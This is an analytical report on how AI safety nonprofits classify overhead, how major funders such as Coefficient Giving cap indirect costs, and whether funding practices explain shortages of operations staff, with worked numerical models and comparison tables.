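Computing for an experiment counts as a programme expense and payroll software as a management expense. At an AI research group, computing can cost many times more than the software. The Astra Fellowship, a five-month research programme, gives each fellow a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is about $117,000 per fellow, nearly two-thirds of it for computing, and all of it could reasonably count as programme spending. An organisation that runs large experiments can therefore have a lower overhead ratio than one that mostly writes policy papers, even if their finance teams are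 the same.

Research management is harder to classify as a programme or management expense. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that hosts the Astra Fellowship, has a research programme manager who designs and leads research management across the programmes it supports. Helping researchers plan projects and meet deadlines is programme work, while recruiting staff and preparing the organisation's budget are management, but the same person may do both. The accounts don't show whether that person does either well, or whether researchers would otherwise be doing the work themselves.

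Security can also be counted as either programme spending or overhead, and the choice can substantially change a small organisation's overhead ratio. A security engineer who cost $250,000 would account for 3% of METR's 2024 spending but 17% of Palisade's budget, which is more than Palisade's entire current overhead.

Organisations often seem to settle these questions with a formula. MATS assigned 31% of its directors' pay to management, and the same share of other salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. Directors and other staff are unlikely to have spent the same share of their time on management, though 31% may well be a reasonable estimate. If MATS had used 21% instead, its overhead ratio would have been 19.9%.

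### When operations are the programme

BERI's main purpose is to do administrative work for university researchers. In 2024 it supported groups at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge and other universities free of charge. When BERI arranges a contract or buys computers for one of these groups, the cost is a programme expense because this work is part of its mission. A research organisation that did the same for its own staff might have to count some of the cost as management.

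A comparison with MATS shows how much this matters:

| Share of cost reported as management | MATS | BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting fees | 100% | 3% |
| Legal fees | 85% | 3% |
| Information technology | 90% | 2% |
| Rent and other occupancy costs | 75% | 1% |

With the same spending on operations, BERI's overhead ratio would rise from 5.5% to 12.3% if it divided these four costs as MATS does, and MATS's would fall from 24.3% to 19.5% if it divided them as BERI does.

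BERI assigned the same share, 96.9%, of its accounting, legal and other professional fees to programmes, which suggests it used a single formula. An audit of BERI itself would normally count as a management expense, but the formula may have put most of that cost under programmes. Any such error would be small, since all of BERI's accounting fees came to $32,320, or 0.4% of its spending.

BERI also distributed $2.5 million in grants, which count as programme spending and take relatively little administration. Without the grants, its ratio would have been 8.3%, or 18.5% if it had also divided the four costs as MATS does. So most of the gap between the lowest and highest ratios in the table comes from grants and differences in how costs are classified.

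More than half of the money BERI granted went to MATS. BERI counts it as a programme expense when making the grant, and MATS counts it as an expense again when spending it, possibly on overhead such as accounting. BERI also reported about $1.6 million of direct spending on the MATS programme. Adding this to MATS's own expenses would lower MATS's overhead ratio from 24.3% to about 16%, before counting any of BERI's management costs. MATS's 2024 return is its first with any income or spending, and it covers only part of the programme's costs that year.

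Grants have an even larger effect at the Future of Life Institute. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* reports management expenses of $1.55 million for 2024, and these rose to $1.87 million in 2025. The institute's overhead ratio still fell from 8.9% to 4.0%, mainly because its grants rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million. With grants excluded from both years, the ratio fell from 15.3% to 9.6%, because the institute's other programmes also doubled in size.

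Several other organisations in the field supply things that research groups would otherwise have to arrange themselves. The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute* describes a shared workspace in Berkeley that hosts over 200 people a week. Constellation used to be a programme of Redwood Research. According to Siviq, when Constellation became a separate charity, Redwood gave it a $250,000 grant and transferred $429,955 of improvements to the leased building. Providing desks is part of Constellation's programme, even when the person using one is another organisation's bookkeeper.

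The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, runs a computing cluster for outside researchers. Its *AISN #45* (2024) reports that the cluster supported 77 new papers that year. Maintaining the cluster is operations work in the ordinary sense, but it is also a programme. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts the organisation's 2024 budget at about $7.2 million, so a large computing bill classed as programme spending could noticeably lower its overhead ratio.

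Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* calls the organisation the main infrastructure provider for the rationality and AI safety communities. It asks donors for about $3 million to run the forum and the venue for twelve months. The $818,217 in Lightcone's 2024 return is far less than that, so either its costs were growing very fast or much of its spending went through other accounts. Either way, 12.7% is a poor guide to the cost of administering the whole operation.

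Under these arrangements, a research group's overhead may be low because another organisation's programme supports its operations. A group that works from a subsidised desk at Constellation, or has BERI handle its purchases, can report very little overhead and still have decent operations. Another group with the same overhead ratio might have no such support.

### What the balance sheet adds

The accounts also show how much of its savings an organisation can spend freely. At the end of 2024, MATS had $3.4 million in net assets, but donors had restricted the use of 87% of that. The other $438,643 would have covered less than two months of spending at that year's rate. BERI's unrestricted $891,498 would have lasted about six weeks.

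This doesn't mean either of them was struggling to pay an accountant, because a donor may restrict a grant to a whole programme, including its administration, or to a later year. But an organisation with few unrestricted reserves may find it harder to replace its finance system or hire a manager before a new grant arrives, and its overhead ratio won't show this.

### Counting research time

An organisation can also have low overhead because its researchers do the administration. Suppose organisations A and B each have $2 million a year, and a researcher costs $200,000. A spends 10% on overhead and employs nine researchers, who lose a quarter of their time to administrative work such as booking travel, chasing invoices and hiring. B spends 20% on overhead and employs eight researchers, who lose 5% of their time. B therefore gets the equivalent of 7.6 full-time researchers, compared with 6.75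 for A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported overhead | $200,000 (10%) | $400,000 (20%) |
| Researchers | 9 | 8 |
| Research time lost | 25% | 5% |
| Full-time equivalents of research | 6.75 | 7.6 |
| Total cost per full-time equivalent | $296,000 | $263,000 |

B gets about 13% more research time from the same budget, despite having twice the overhead. The numbers are invented, and A could easily come out ahead with different ones. If A's researchers lost only 10% of their time, A would have the equivalent of 8.1 full-time researchers, more than B.

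To find the general condition, let T be the budget, s the cost of a researcher, o the overhead ratio and a the share of researchers' time lost to administration. The organisation can employ T(1 − o)/s researchers, and each spends a share 1 − a of the time on research. Total research time is therefore

R = T(1 − o)(1 − a) / s

T and s are the same for both organisations, so they cancel, and B does more research when

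(1 − o_B)(1 − a_B) > (1 − o_A)(1 − a_A)

In the example, the left side is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the right side is 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675. B would come out ahead as long as its researchers lost less than 15.6% of their time. The extra $200,000 of overhead therefore has to cut the loss from 25% by at least 9.4 percentage points to pay for itself. An operations team might not achieve that, but the target doesn't seem unreasonable.

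A's 10% is also wrong if the researchers spent their lost time running the organisation. A quarter of nine researchers' pay is $450,000, and charging it to management would raise A's overhead ratio to 32.5%. The same correction would add $80,000 at B, for a ratio of 24%. With accurate timesheets, the overhead ratio would have ranked the two organisations correctly, so the problem in this version of the example is more with A's records than with the ratio itself.

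Timesheets wouldn't always be enough, though. Some of the work that distracts researchers counts as a programme expense, such as repairing the computers they use for experiments or arranging a trip to present a paper. If half of the lost time in both organisations were of this kind, the corrected ratios would be 21.3% for A and 22% for B. A would again have the slightly lower ratio, even though it still gets less research done.

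More overhead also helps less and less. Say each additional 5% of the budget spent on operations halves the time that researchers lose, starting from A's position:

| Overhead ratio | Research time lost | Full-time equivalents of research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 6.75 |
| 15% | 12.5% | 7.44 |
| 20% | 6.3% | 7.50 |
| 25% | 3.1% | 7.27 |
| 30% | 1.6% | 6.89 |

Most of the gain comes from the first step. By 25% the organisation is giving up more researchers than the saved time is worth, and at 30% it is almost back where it started. The 20% figure is not a recommendation, because the best ratio depends entirely on the assumed halving.

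Overhead that saves no research time is waste in this model. If a third organisation spent 20% on overhead and its researchers still lost a quarter of their time, it would have the equivalent of only six full-time researchers, fewer than either A or B. New approval forms or badly chosen software could reduce that number further by increasing both overhead and lost time.

The model includes only the time that operations staff save. A security engineer may be worth employing even if the job takes up a few hours of researchers' time each month. The credits that attackers used up at METR were worth a year's pay for three of these researchers.

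## How do the funders of AI safety treat overhead?

For AI safety nonprofits, the opinions of donors in general matter less than what a few grantmakers will fund. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

### Who pays

The estimates below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the donation platform Manifund's list of the main funders, last updated in November.

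| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
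| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

On these figures, Coefficient's share is 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Both numbers are rough. Funders on the list give to each other, so some money is counted twice, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

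The table also makes the field look more diverse than it is. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The investor Jaan Tallinn is funding the rest, and also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, if others matched it.

Governments and companies contribute much less. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pool of just over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers universities awards of about $1.5 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that an industry-backed fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, though Manifund thinks this fund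 is now winding down. Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers is larger, at $250 million over five years, but it consists of computing, which a nonprofit can't use to pay for operations such as accounting.

An organisation may have several of these funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a university research centre and the industry-backed fund as FAR.AI's principal supporters.

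Small donors provide very little. Anyone can give to a project through Manifund, which expects to handle about $8 million in 2026. Even if all of that came from small donors, it would be 0.4% of the total in the table. Longview is closing its fund for smaller donors, which *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* advertised. Some people also give directly to organisations, as Lightcone Infrastructure asked them to in its appeal, so the true share is higher. Still, the experiments on overhead aversion mostly studied small donors, the group AI safety nonprofits depend on least.

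This may change as employees of AI companies become rich. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of funding to AI companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since listed. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Nobody knows yet whether these new donors will study budgets as foundations do or look up the overhead ratio as other donors do. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends heavily on AI, so a crash in AI companies' value could shrink the wealth of old and new donors at the same time.

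### What the written rules allow

Coefficient Giving limits indirect costs to 10% for universities and calls this limit “non-negotiable”. For other organisations, including AI safety nonprofits, it “typically” limits indirect costs to 15% of direct costs, and it invites grantees with concerns to raise them.

Coefficient Giving also doesn't let the main grantee charge indirect costs on money it passes to others. If a university has $500,000 of direct costs and passes $200,000 of that to a partner, it can charge 10% of only the remaining $300,000. GiveWell, by contrast, counts part of a subgrant when calculating indirect costs.

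Giving What We Can applies its 10% limit on overhead in project grants to both universities and other organisations. The limit dates from October 2022 and applies only to organisations that joined the platform after that. Its policy describes the limit both as 10% of direct costs and as 10% of the grant, which would be 11.1% of direct costs.

The Astera Institute, which mainly backs one AI safety group, Simplex, has the strictest rule. Its *Our Indirect Costs Policy* bars grantees from spending any of the award on indirect costs unless the grant agreement expressly permits it, and caps that spending at 10% of the award. The Foresight Institute also set a 10% limit in a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, according to Manifund. But Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers successful applicants office space and computing as well as money, so some of them need less overhead.

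Other funders publish less about overhead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's FAQ sets no limit on it, and neither does EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Transformative AI Fund mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects, which may have few shared costs. Manifund mentions overhead rules for almost no funders, so Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project may well have rules that it doesn't mention.

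Coefficient's limits match those the Gates Foundation set for US universities and other nonprofits in its *Historical Indirect Cost Policy* (2010). Some large foundations, including the Hewlett Foundation and the Heising-Simons Foundation, are more generous to nonprofits.

| Funder | Limit for universities | Limit for other nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% | typically 15% |
| Giving What We Can, project grants | 10% | 10% |
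| Astera Institute | 0%, or 10% of the award if agreed | 0%, or 10% of the award if agreed |
| Gates Foundation, 2010 | 10% | 15% |
| Hewlett Foundation | normally 10% | no fixed limit |
| Heising-Simons Foundation | 15% | no fixed limit |

MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* is even more generous, adding a flat 29% to project grants. Until 2020, MacArthur capped indirect costs at 15%. Ariadne and EDGE Funders Alliance's *Synthesis report* explains that the new figure comes from research on what financially healthy organisations spend. The stated policy of AI safety's main funder is therefore about average for universities and rather strict for nonprofits.

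### General support

Overhead caps mostly don't apply to general support. Nobody seems to have worked out how much AI safety money arrives in this form, but Coefficient makes some grants of this kind. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $2,995,207 “General Support” grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2025 BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field, received $25.6 million in general support over three years, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also offered general support to organisations.

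Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants seem to work in a similar way. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $160 million for a new organisation, Resolution. It describes these grants as money for organisations to grow, but the grant agreements might still restrict how the money can be spent. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024. At $35 million a year it would have about twelve times as much, and if its overhead ratio stayed at 9.4%, its overhead budget would rise from $275,000 to $3.3 million. The grant therefore doesn't seem intended to keep Redwood from hiring staff such as accountants.

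Coefficient says it encourages its strongest grantees to consider what they could do with bigger budgets, and gives computing and higher salaries as examples. Higher salaries could help an organisation hire a good operations manager as well as researchers.

General support is less common elsewhere. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (2020) found that it made up 21% of the grants in its data on foundations in the ten years before the pandemic, and that multiyear general support made up only 12.4%. In a later sample, the share of grantees with general support rose from 23% to 30% (Center for Effective Philanthropy, *Foundation Changes in Response to Pandemic Corroborated in CEP's Grantee Perception Report*). BlueDot's three-year grant would have been unusual by these standards. But a few large grants can make up most of a funder's general support, and BlueDot's grant doesn't help a small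 research group with a single project grant.

Some restricted grants are also narrower than others. A grant for a five-month training programme may cover everything the organisation does, including payroll, while a grant for one paper probably won't. In both cases, Coefficient Giving expects the grantee to return unspent money or ask for an extension, which makes it hard to build reserves from restricted grants.

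### The gap a cap leaves

Suppose a nonprofit's project has direct costs D of $1 million, and the organisation's true indirect cost rate t is 30%. If the funder's cap c is 15%, the amount the nonprofit must find elsewhere is

G = D(t − c) = $1,000,000 × (0.30 − 0.15) = $150,000

The gap is (t − c) / (1 + t), or 11.5%, of the project's full cost. It is much bigger for a university with a negotiated rate of 55% under Coefficient's 10% cap.

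| | Nonprofit | University |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Indirect costs at the full rate | $300,000 | $550,000 |
| Full cost | $1,300,000 | $1,550,000 |
| Most the grant will pay | $1,150,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Gap | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Gap as a share of full cost | 11.5% | 29.0% |

The university's figure is probably too high. Negotiated rates usually don't apply to some direct costs, such as expensive equipment and tuition. If these made up $300,000 of the $1 million, the university would normally charge 55% of the other $700,000, or $385,000, and the gap would be $285,000. The rate is also a campus-wide average, and a philosopher who works on AI safety and needs only a desk costs the university less than a chemist does.

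The nonprofit's gap is smaller but harder to fill. A university can cover its gap with tuition fees, donations and other grants. An AI safety nonprofit might have a general support grant of $500,000, and filling the gap would take 30% of it. If it has only project grants with the same cap, it has to do without something or get the funder to count more of its costs as direct.

That second option is common. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* requires researchers whose sponsor pays less than 15% to make up the difference, for example by charging costs directly to the project. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists the Grable Foundation at 0%, but adds that applicants can ask for direct administrative expenses if the budget justifies them. Where a cap works like this, it mainly changes how costs are labelled. The funder may pay for the same bookkeeper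 under either heading, but a small organisation needs decent records to show how much time the bookkeeper spent on each project.

When a field has many funders, each has a reason to pay for research and leave overhead, such as rent, to the others. Coefficient has less reason to do this because it provides around half of the field's money. If it refuses to pay a grantee's indirect costs on one grant, the grantee may well have to cover them from another Coefficient grant. A cap can then create pointless paperwork, but a sensible funder of that size shouldn't want its grantees to lack accountants. Small organisations that Coefficient doesn't fund don't have this protection.

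### Why have a cap at all?

The case for setting a low overhead rate is strongest when the grantee is a university. Many universities charge less than their standard rate if the funder has a published policy that applies to every applicant, so a funder can save a lot of money just by announcing a low rate. This works partly because the funder refuses to negotiate, which lets a researcher tell the university that nobody at the foundation has the power to agree to more.

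Open Philanthropy lists a $5.4 million grant for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Under the 10% cap, at most $493,000 of a grant that size could go to indirect costs. At a hypothetical rate of 55%, indirect costs would take $1.92 million, so the cap would leave $1.43 million more for the researchers. A grant of any size pays for 1.55 / 1.10 = 1.41 times as much direct work at 10% as at 55%.

Critics reply that the university still has to pay for overhead such as heating. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), from the largest US teachers' union, notes that universities are already the second-largest funder of academic research after the federal government. If a university covers the gap from tuition or general donations, the cap shifts part of the cost to students or other donors. A funder who thinks AI safety is unusually important might accept that, but the cap saves money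 overall only if the university also becomes more efficient or the overhead was never needed.

None of this applies well to nonprofits. A small AI safety organisation rarely has other money that it would otherwise spend on something less useful, so bargaining it down mostly leaves it short of money. Hewlett and Heising-Simons seem to accept this distinction, because they set a rate for universities but discuss the true cost of a project with nonprofits.

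A standard rate benefits nonprofits too, by sparing them the time that some chief executives in Bridgespan's study spent arguing about rates. But a flat 29%, like MacArthur's, would save as much time as a flat 15%, and it would shrink the nonprofit's gap on the $1 million project above from $150,000 to $10,000.

### The federal cap

The US government has traditionally paid universities much higher overhead rates than foundations do, but it has tried to lower its rates to match theirs. Each university negotiates its own rate with the government, and according to NEA, some exceed 60%. The part for administration has had a ceiling of 26% since the 1990s, so in a 55% rate, at least 29 percentage points are for buildings and other facilities.

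In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15% on any university grant, including existing ones. It argued that universities readily accept grants from foundations that pay far less than the government. States, universities and medical schools sued. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the cap within days and permanently that April, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026, because Congress had forbidden the agency to depart from negotiated rates in this way. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense announced 15% caps of their own in 2025, and courts stopped those too. (The 15% that federal rules allow recipients without a negotiated rate is a separate matter.)

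The comparison with foundations leaves out how much research foundations fund. For example, a university might have $100 million of direct research costs and a true indirect rate of 55%, with the government funding 90% of the research and foundations the rest.

| | Government pays 55% | Government pays 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on government grants | $0 | $36 million |
| Gap on foundation grants at 10% | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
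| Total gap | $4.5 million | $40.5 million |
| Share of full cost | 2.9% | 26.1% |

A university can accept a 10% overhead rate from a foundation because the foundation funds little of its research. It would have far more trouble if its main funder paid only 15%. Coefficient is a minor funder for a large university but a major one for many AI safety nonprofits, which is another reason to treat universities and nonprofits differently.

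Federal overhead policy has little direct effect on AI safety nonprofits, since they get little federal money. University groups are more exposed. If a university charged 55% overhead on all the direct costs of a $1.5 million award from the DARPA and National Science Foundation programme, the award would pay for $968,000 of direct work, compared with $1.3 million at 15%. A lower federal rate could therefore give a research group more to spend, but leave its university less able to house the group or less willing to accept another grant that pays only 10% overhead.

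### Fiscal sponsors

Groups without their own charity pay for overhead more visibly, through a fiscal sponsor's fee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund won't recommend grants to individual researchers unless they have a sponsor, and Coefficient Giving suggests that new organisations consider one.

The sponsor can take over a great deal of work. Under the most comprehensive arrangement in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), Superbloom, a nonprofit that sponsors projects in many fields, employs the project's staff, receives the donations and bears full legal liability. It charges a percentage fee and bills separately for needs beyond its standard services.

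Whether a fee fits under a cap depends on what each percentage refers to. MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy FAQs* explains that MacArthur counts the sponsor's fee as part of a project's indirect costs. Suppose another funder does the same, with a 10% cap on direct costs, and a sponsor charges 10% of everything it receives. On a grant of $110,000, the cap allows $10,000 of indirect costs, but the fee is $11,000. To cover a fee f on the whole grant, the allowed rate r must be at least

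r = f / (1 − f)

which is 11.1% for a 10% fee. Under a 15% cap the fee fits, but there isn't much left. On a grant of $115,000, the sponsor takes $11,500 of the $15,000 allowance, and the project has $3,500 for any shared costs that the sponsor doesn't cover.

The fee may still be good value, because a two-person project that hired its own accountant, payroll service and lawyer would probably spend more than $11,500 on them. Those costs would be harder to see because they wouldn't appear on a single line of the budget.

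### What funders spend on themselves

Funders also have overhead. Lightcone Commons adds a 5% fee to grants, with 3% for the platform and 2% for the people who evaluate applications, though large donors pay less. If its first round reaches the expected $45 million, the full fee would be $2.25 million. It agreed to waive the fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution of about $2 million, which saved the fund around $100,000.

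The AI Risk Mitigation Fund advertises that it takes no fee and raises money for its running costs separately, so somebody still pays for its work. The letters from the education foundation showed that donors can find that kind of offer very attractive.

A funder that makes large grants can most easily keep its fee low. Earlier in 2026 a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, distributed $1 million among 33 projects chosen from 581 applications. If each application had taken two hours to review at $75 an hour, the reviews would have cost $87,150, or 8.7% of the money granted. If Coefficient spent the same amount investigating its $160 million grant to Resolution, that would be 0.05% of the grant. The difference between these percentages comes from the size of the grants, so a donor couldn't use it to judge which funder chose better.

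Staff numbers vary just as widely. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time employees working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. Its grants go partly through Manifund, so Manifund's costs may include some of the administrative work. Coefficient's head of AI safety grantmaking says that limited staff time is the main constraint on its work.

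The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) comes closest to showing the risk of spending too little on running a funder. It had historically made 100 to 200 grants a year, but the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put its staff, all part-time, at the equivalent of about one full-time employee. Its public records show only 20 grants in 2025, and it had published no narrative report on grants made after March 2024. In *Closing the LTFF*, its managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back, partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work, so thin staffing may not have been the cause. But *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund's successor will have a full-time team.

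Funders can also create overhead for their grantees. Coefficient Giving recommends some of its grants through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which requires reports on certain grants, often those to organisations abroad, to meet its own legal obligations. Coefficient says it typically does not see these reports, and encourages grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

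## Are AI safety organisations short of operational capacity, and do funders cause it?

A cap on indirect costs gives a nonprofit a reason to skimp on operations, but it doesn't show that any AI safety nonprofit has done so. Most of the evidence about their operational capacity comes from asking their leaders which posts they struggle to fill.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the 38 leaders surveyed had particular trouble finding good chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and director of operations. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, and concludes that technical AI safety lacks executives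 and research managers.

These accounts agree, but the same careers charity published all three. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents, warns that much of the published information on hiring comes from Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. A hard-to-fill vacancy also doesn't prove that the organisation works badly in the meantime.

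### Missing records and reluctant managers

Linnik and Ismaili's interview study comes closer to describing how these organisations work internally. The participant from the six-year-old organisation with no record of its decisions had to reconstruct them by tracking down a chain of former staff. Another described operations teams that had no operations experience, approached decisions as researchers would, and produced work that needed correcting. At one organisation, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning to manage people from courses and AI tools. Leaders of young organisations split their time between research and operations and put off hiring anyone.

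One leader, at a small, established research organisation, disagreed, saying that operations staffing was not among the main worries and that a hire through a personal referral had solved the most recent difficulty. Linnik and Ismaili had approached about 20 organisations but held few interviews, one of which was a second conversation with someone they had already interviewed. They heard so little from technical research groups that the study can't show whether those groups mostly resemble this organisation or the others. They were also trying to move into AI safety from other careers, and acknowledge that this inclines them to see a gap.

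Kairos, a nonprofit that runs programmes to bring people into AI safety, made a broader case with Constellation in April 2026. They count about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, and about seven fellowships for all other kinds of work, with some 300 fellows. They also report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants but often only 0 to 5 who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar with the field.

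The applicant figures are based on Kairos and Constellation's own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know. The fellowship figures are roughly proportional to the number of people in each kind of work. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people do research in the field and a few hundred do the other jobs, which makes very roughly one trainee for every person already working in each group. Research may still be better supplied, since it started with more qualified applicants, but the number of fellowships alone doesn't show this.

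Kairos and Constellation published these figures to launch their own programme, the Generator Residency, which trains people for non-research jobs. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that its first cohort had 27 residents. The figures' link to the programme is a reason to want independent confirmation, but it doesn't discredit them, since an organisation that sees a gap may well start a programme to fill it.

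Job advertisements provide some evidence of demand for operations skills, though not of a shortage. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found that 19% of the AI safety and security jobs on 80,000 Hours' board from 2023 to 2026 called for operations skills. The true share is probably nearer 15%, because the board counted strategy as operations until mid-2024. Of the 349 leadership posts, 36% called for operations skills and only 9% for research skills. The data don't show how long employers had to look for people with these skills.

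### Which operations staff are scarce?

Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, legal work and HR, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and finding talented people. They think experienced professionals from outside the field can usually do hard ops, but that soft ops requires knowledge of AI safety. Zurek's review makes the same distinction. 80,000 Hours adds that even in small teams, other staff or outside consultants almost always handle payroll and taxes, rather than the chief operating officer.

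The reported shortage is mostly of staff who would do little to raise the overhead ratio. Much of the salary of someone hired to run a fellowship, for example, can count as programme spending. Finance, legal and HR staff would raise the ratio most directly, but they seem to be the easiest to find. Chief operating officers and directors of operations are the main exception, because they are scarce and much of their pay counts as management.

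This already fits poorly with the theory that dislike of overhead causes the shortage. If funders objected to overhead, AI safety nonprofits should have run short of bookkeepers before they ran short of programme managers.

### What each cause would look like

Overhead-averse funders are one of at least five possible causes, and each should leave different traces.

| Possible main cause | What one would expect to see |
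|---|---|
| Funders who dislike overhead | Funders cut operations posts from budgets, or founders leave them out of applications |
| Restricted or short grants | Groups with long, flexible grants staff their operations properly, while others can't offer secure jobs |
| Too few experienced people | Organisations with money offer good pay, search widely and still can't fill posts |
| Founders who rank research above management | Organisations that could afford managers hire more researchers instead |
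| Hiring through personal networks | Capable outsiders apply in large numbers, but posts go to people the employer knows or stay empty |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some produce similar evidence. A researcher may be reluctantly managing a team because the founder doesn't value managers, or because the founder spent a year looking for a manager and gave up.

### Do funders refuse to pay for operations?

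There is very little direct evidence that funders cause any shortage. None of the surveys and interview studies above reports a funder cutting an operations post from a budget, or a founder leaving one out of an application for fear of looking wasteful. Linnik and Ismaili noted before their interviews that people often see operations work as “overhead”, but they meant that it has little prestige, which puts people off making a career of it.

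The clearest example of a funder's attitude counts against the idea that funders cause the shortage. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years and thanked the funder for “pushing us to be ambitious”. Kairos is using the money partly to form what it calls a proper operations team. It had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it made the announcement, and planned to have 18 by the end of the year.

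A thank-you to a funder is not a neutral source, and Kairos doesn't say whether the operations team was Coefficient's idea. Its earlier history is also ambiguous. With only three employees, Kairos expanded its support for university groups from 15 student organisers a semester to over 100, and took over and enlarged a research training programme. It says it deliberately kept the team small and ran programmes that cost little per extra participant. But it lists easier access to funding among its reasons for abandoning that strategy, so a lack of money may have limited its operational capacity even if no funder objected to overhead.

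FAR.AI doesn't seem to have worried about looking top-heavy either. It advertised for a *Finance Analyst*, which is clearly an overhead role, and the advertisement describes plans to build an “exceptional finance function” while growing from 30 to 75 people in 18 months.

Coefficient has also explained why good organisations can still be short of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient grantmaker appealed for job applicants, and a commenter asked why groups such as METR and MATS could each still absorb another $10 million. The reply gave four possible reasons:

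- The organisation wants money from other funders, and that is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in a queue for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

None of the four is about overhead, but the last two result from Coefficient's own shortage of staff. A nonprofit could therefore wait months for the money to hire an operations director because its funder has too few employees. The funder would then be causing the nonprofit's shortage, but not because of its opinion of administrators.

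The lack of complaints about overhead is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies mostly asked employers about recruitment, so employers talked about candidates. An organisation that depends on Coefficient for most of its income also has good reason not to criticise it in public. And if founders expect a funder to dislike operations posts, they may never ask for them, and so have no refusal to complain about. Comparing the budgets that organisations first drafted with those they submitted and those funders approved would show whether operations shrank more than research, but no such comparison appears to be public.

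### A job that lasts a year

Short grants could cause a shortage even if funders were happy to pay for operations. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* makes this argument based on its author's interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. According to the essay, grants of a year or less are normal in academia and philanthropy. They suit people early in their careers, but someone with a family and a mortgage will rarely leave a secure job for twelve months of funding. The essay recommends grants of at least two years.

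Slow recruitment makes the problem worse. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, Linnik and Ismaili's follow-up study, one candidate described an eight-month hiring process for a job managing a small team. If an organisation with a 12-month grant took that long to hire an operations director, the director would start with four months of guaranteed pay, or sixteen if the grant lasted 24 months.

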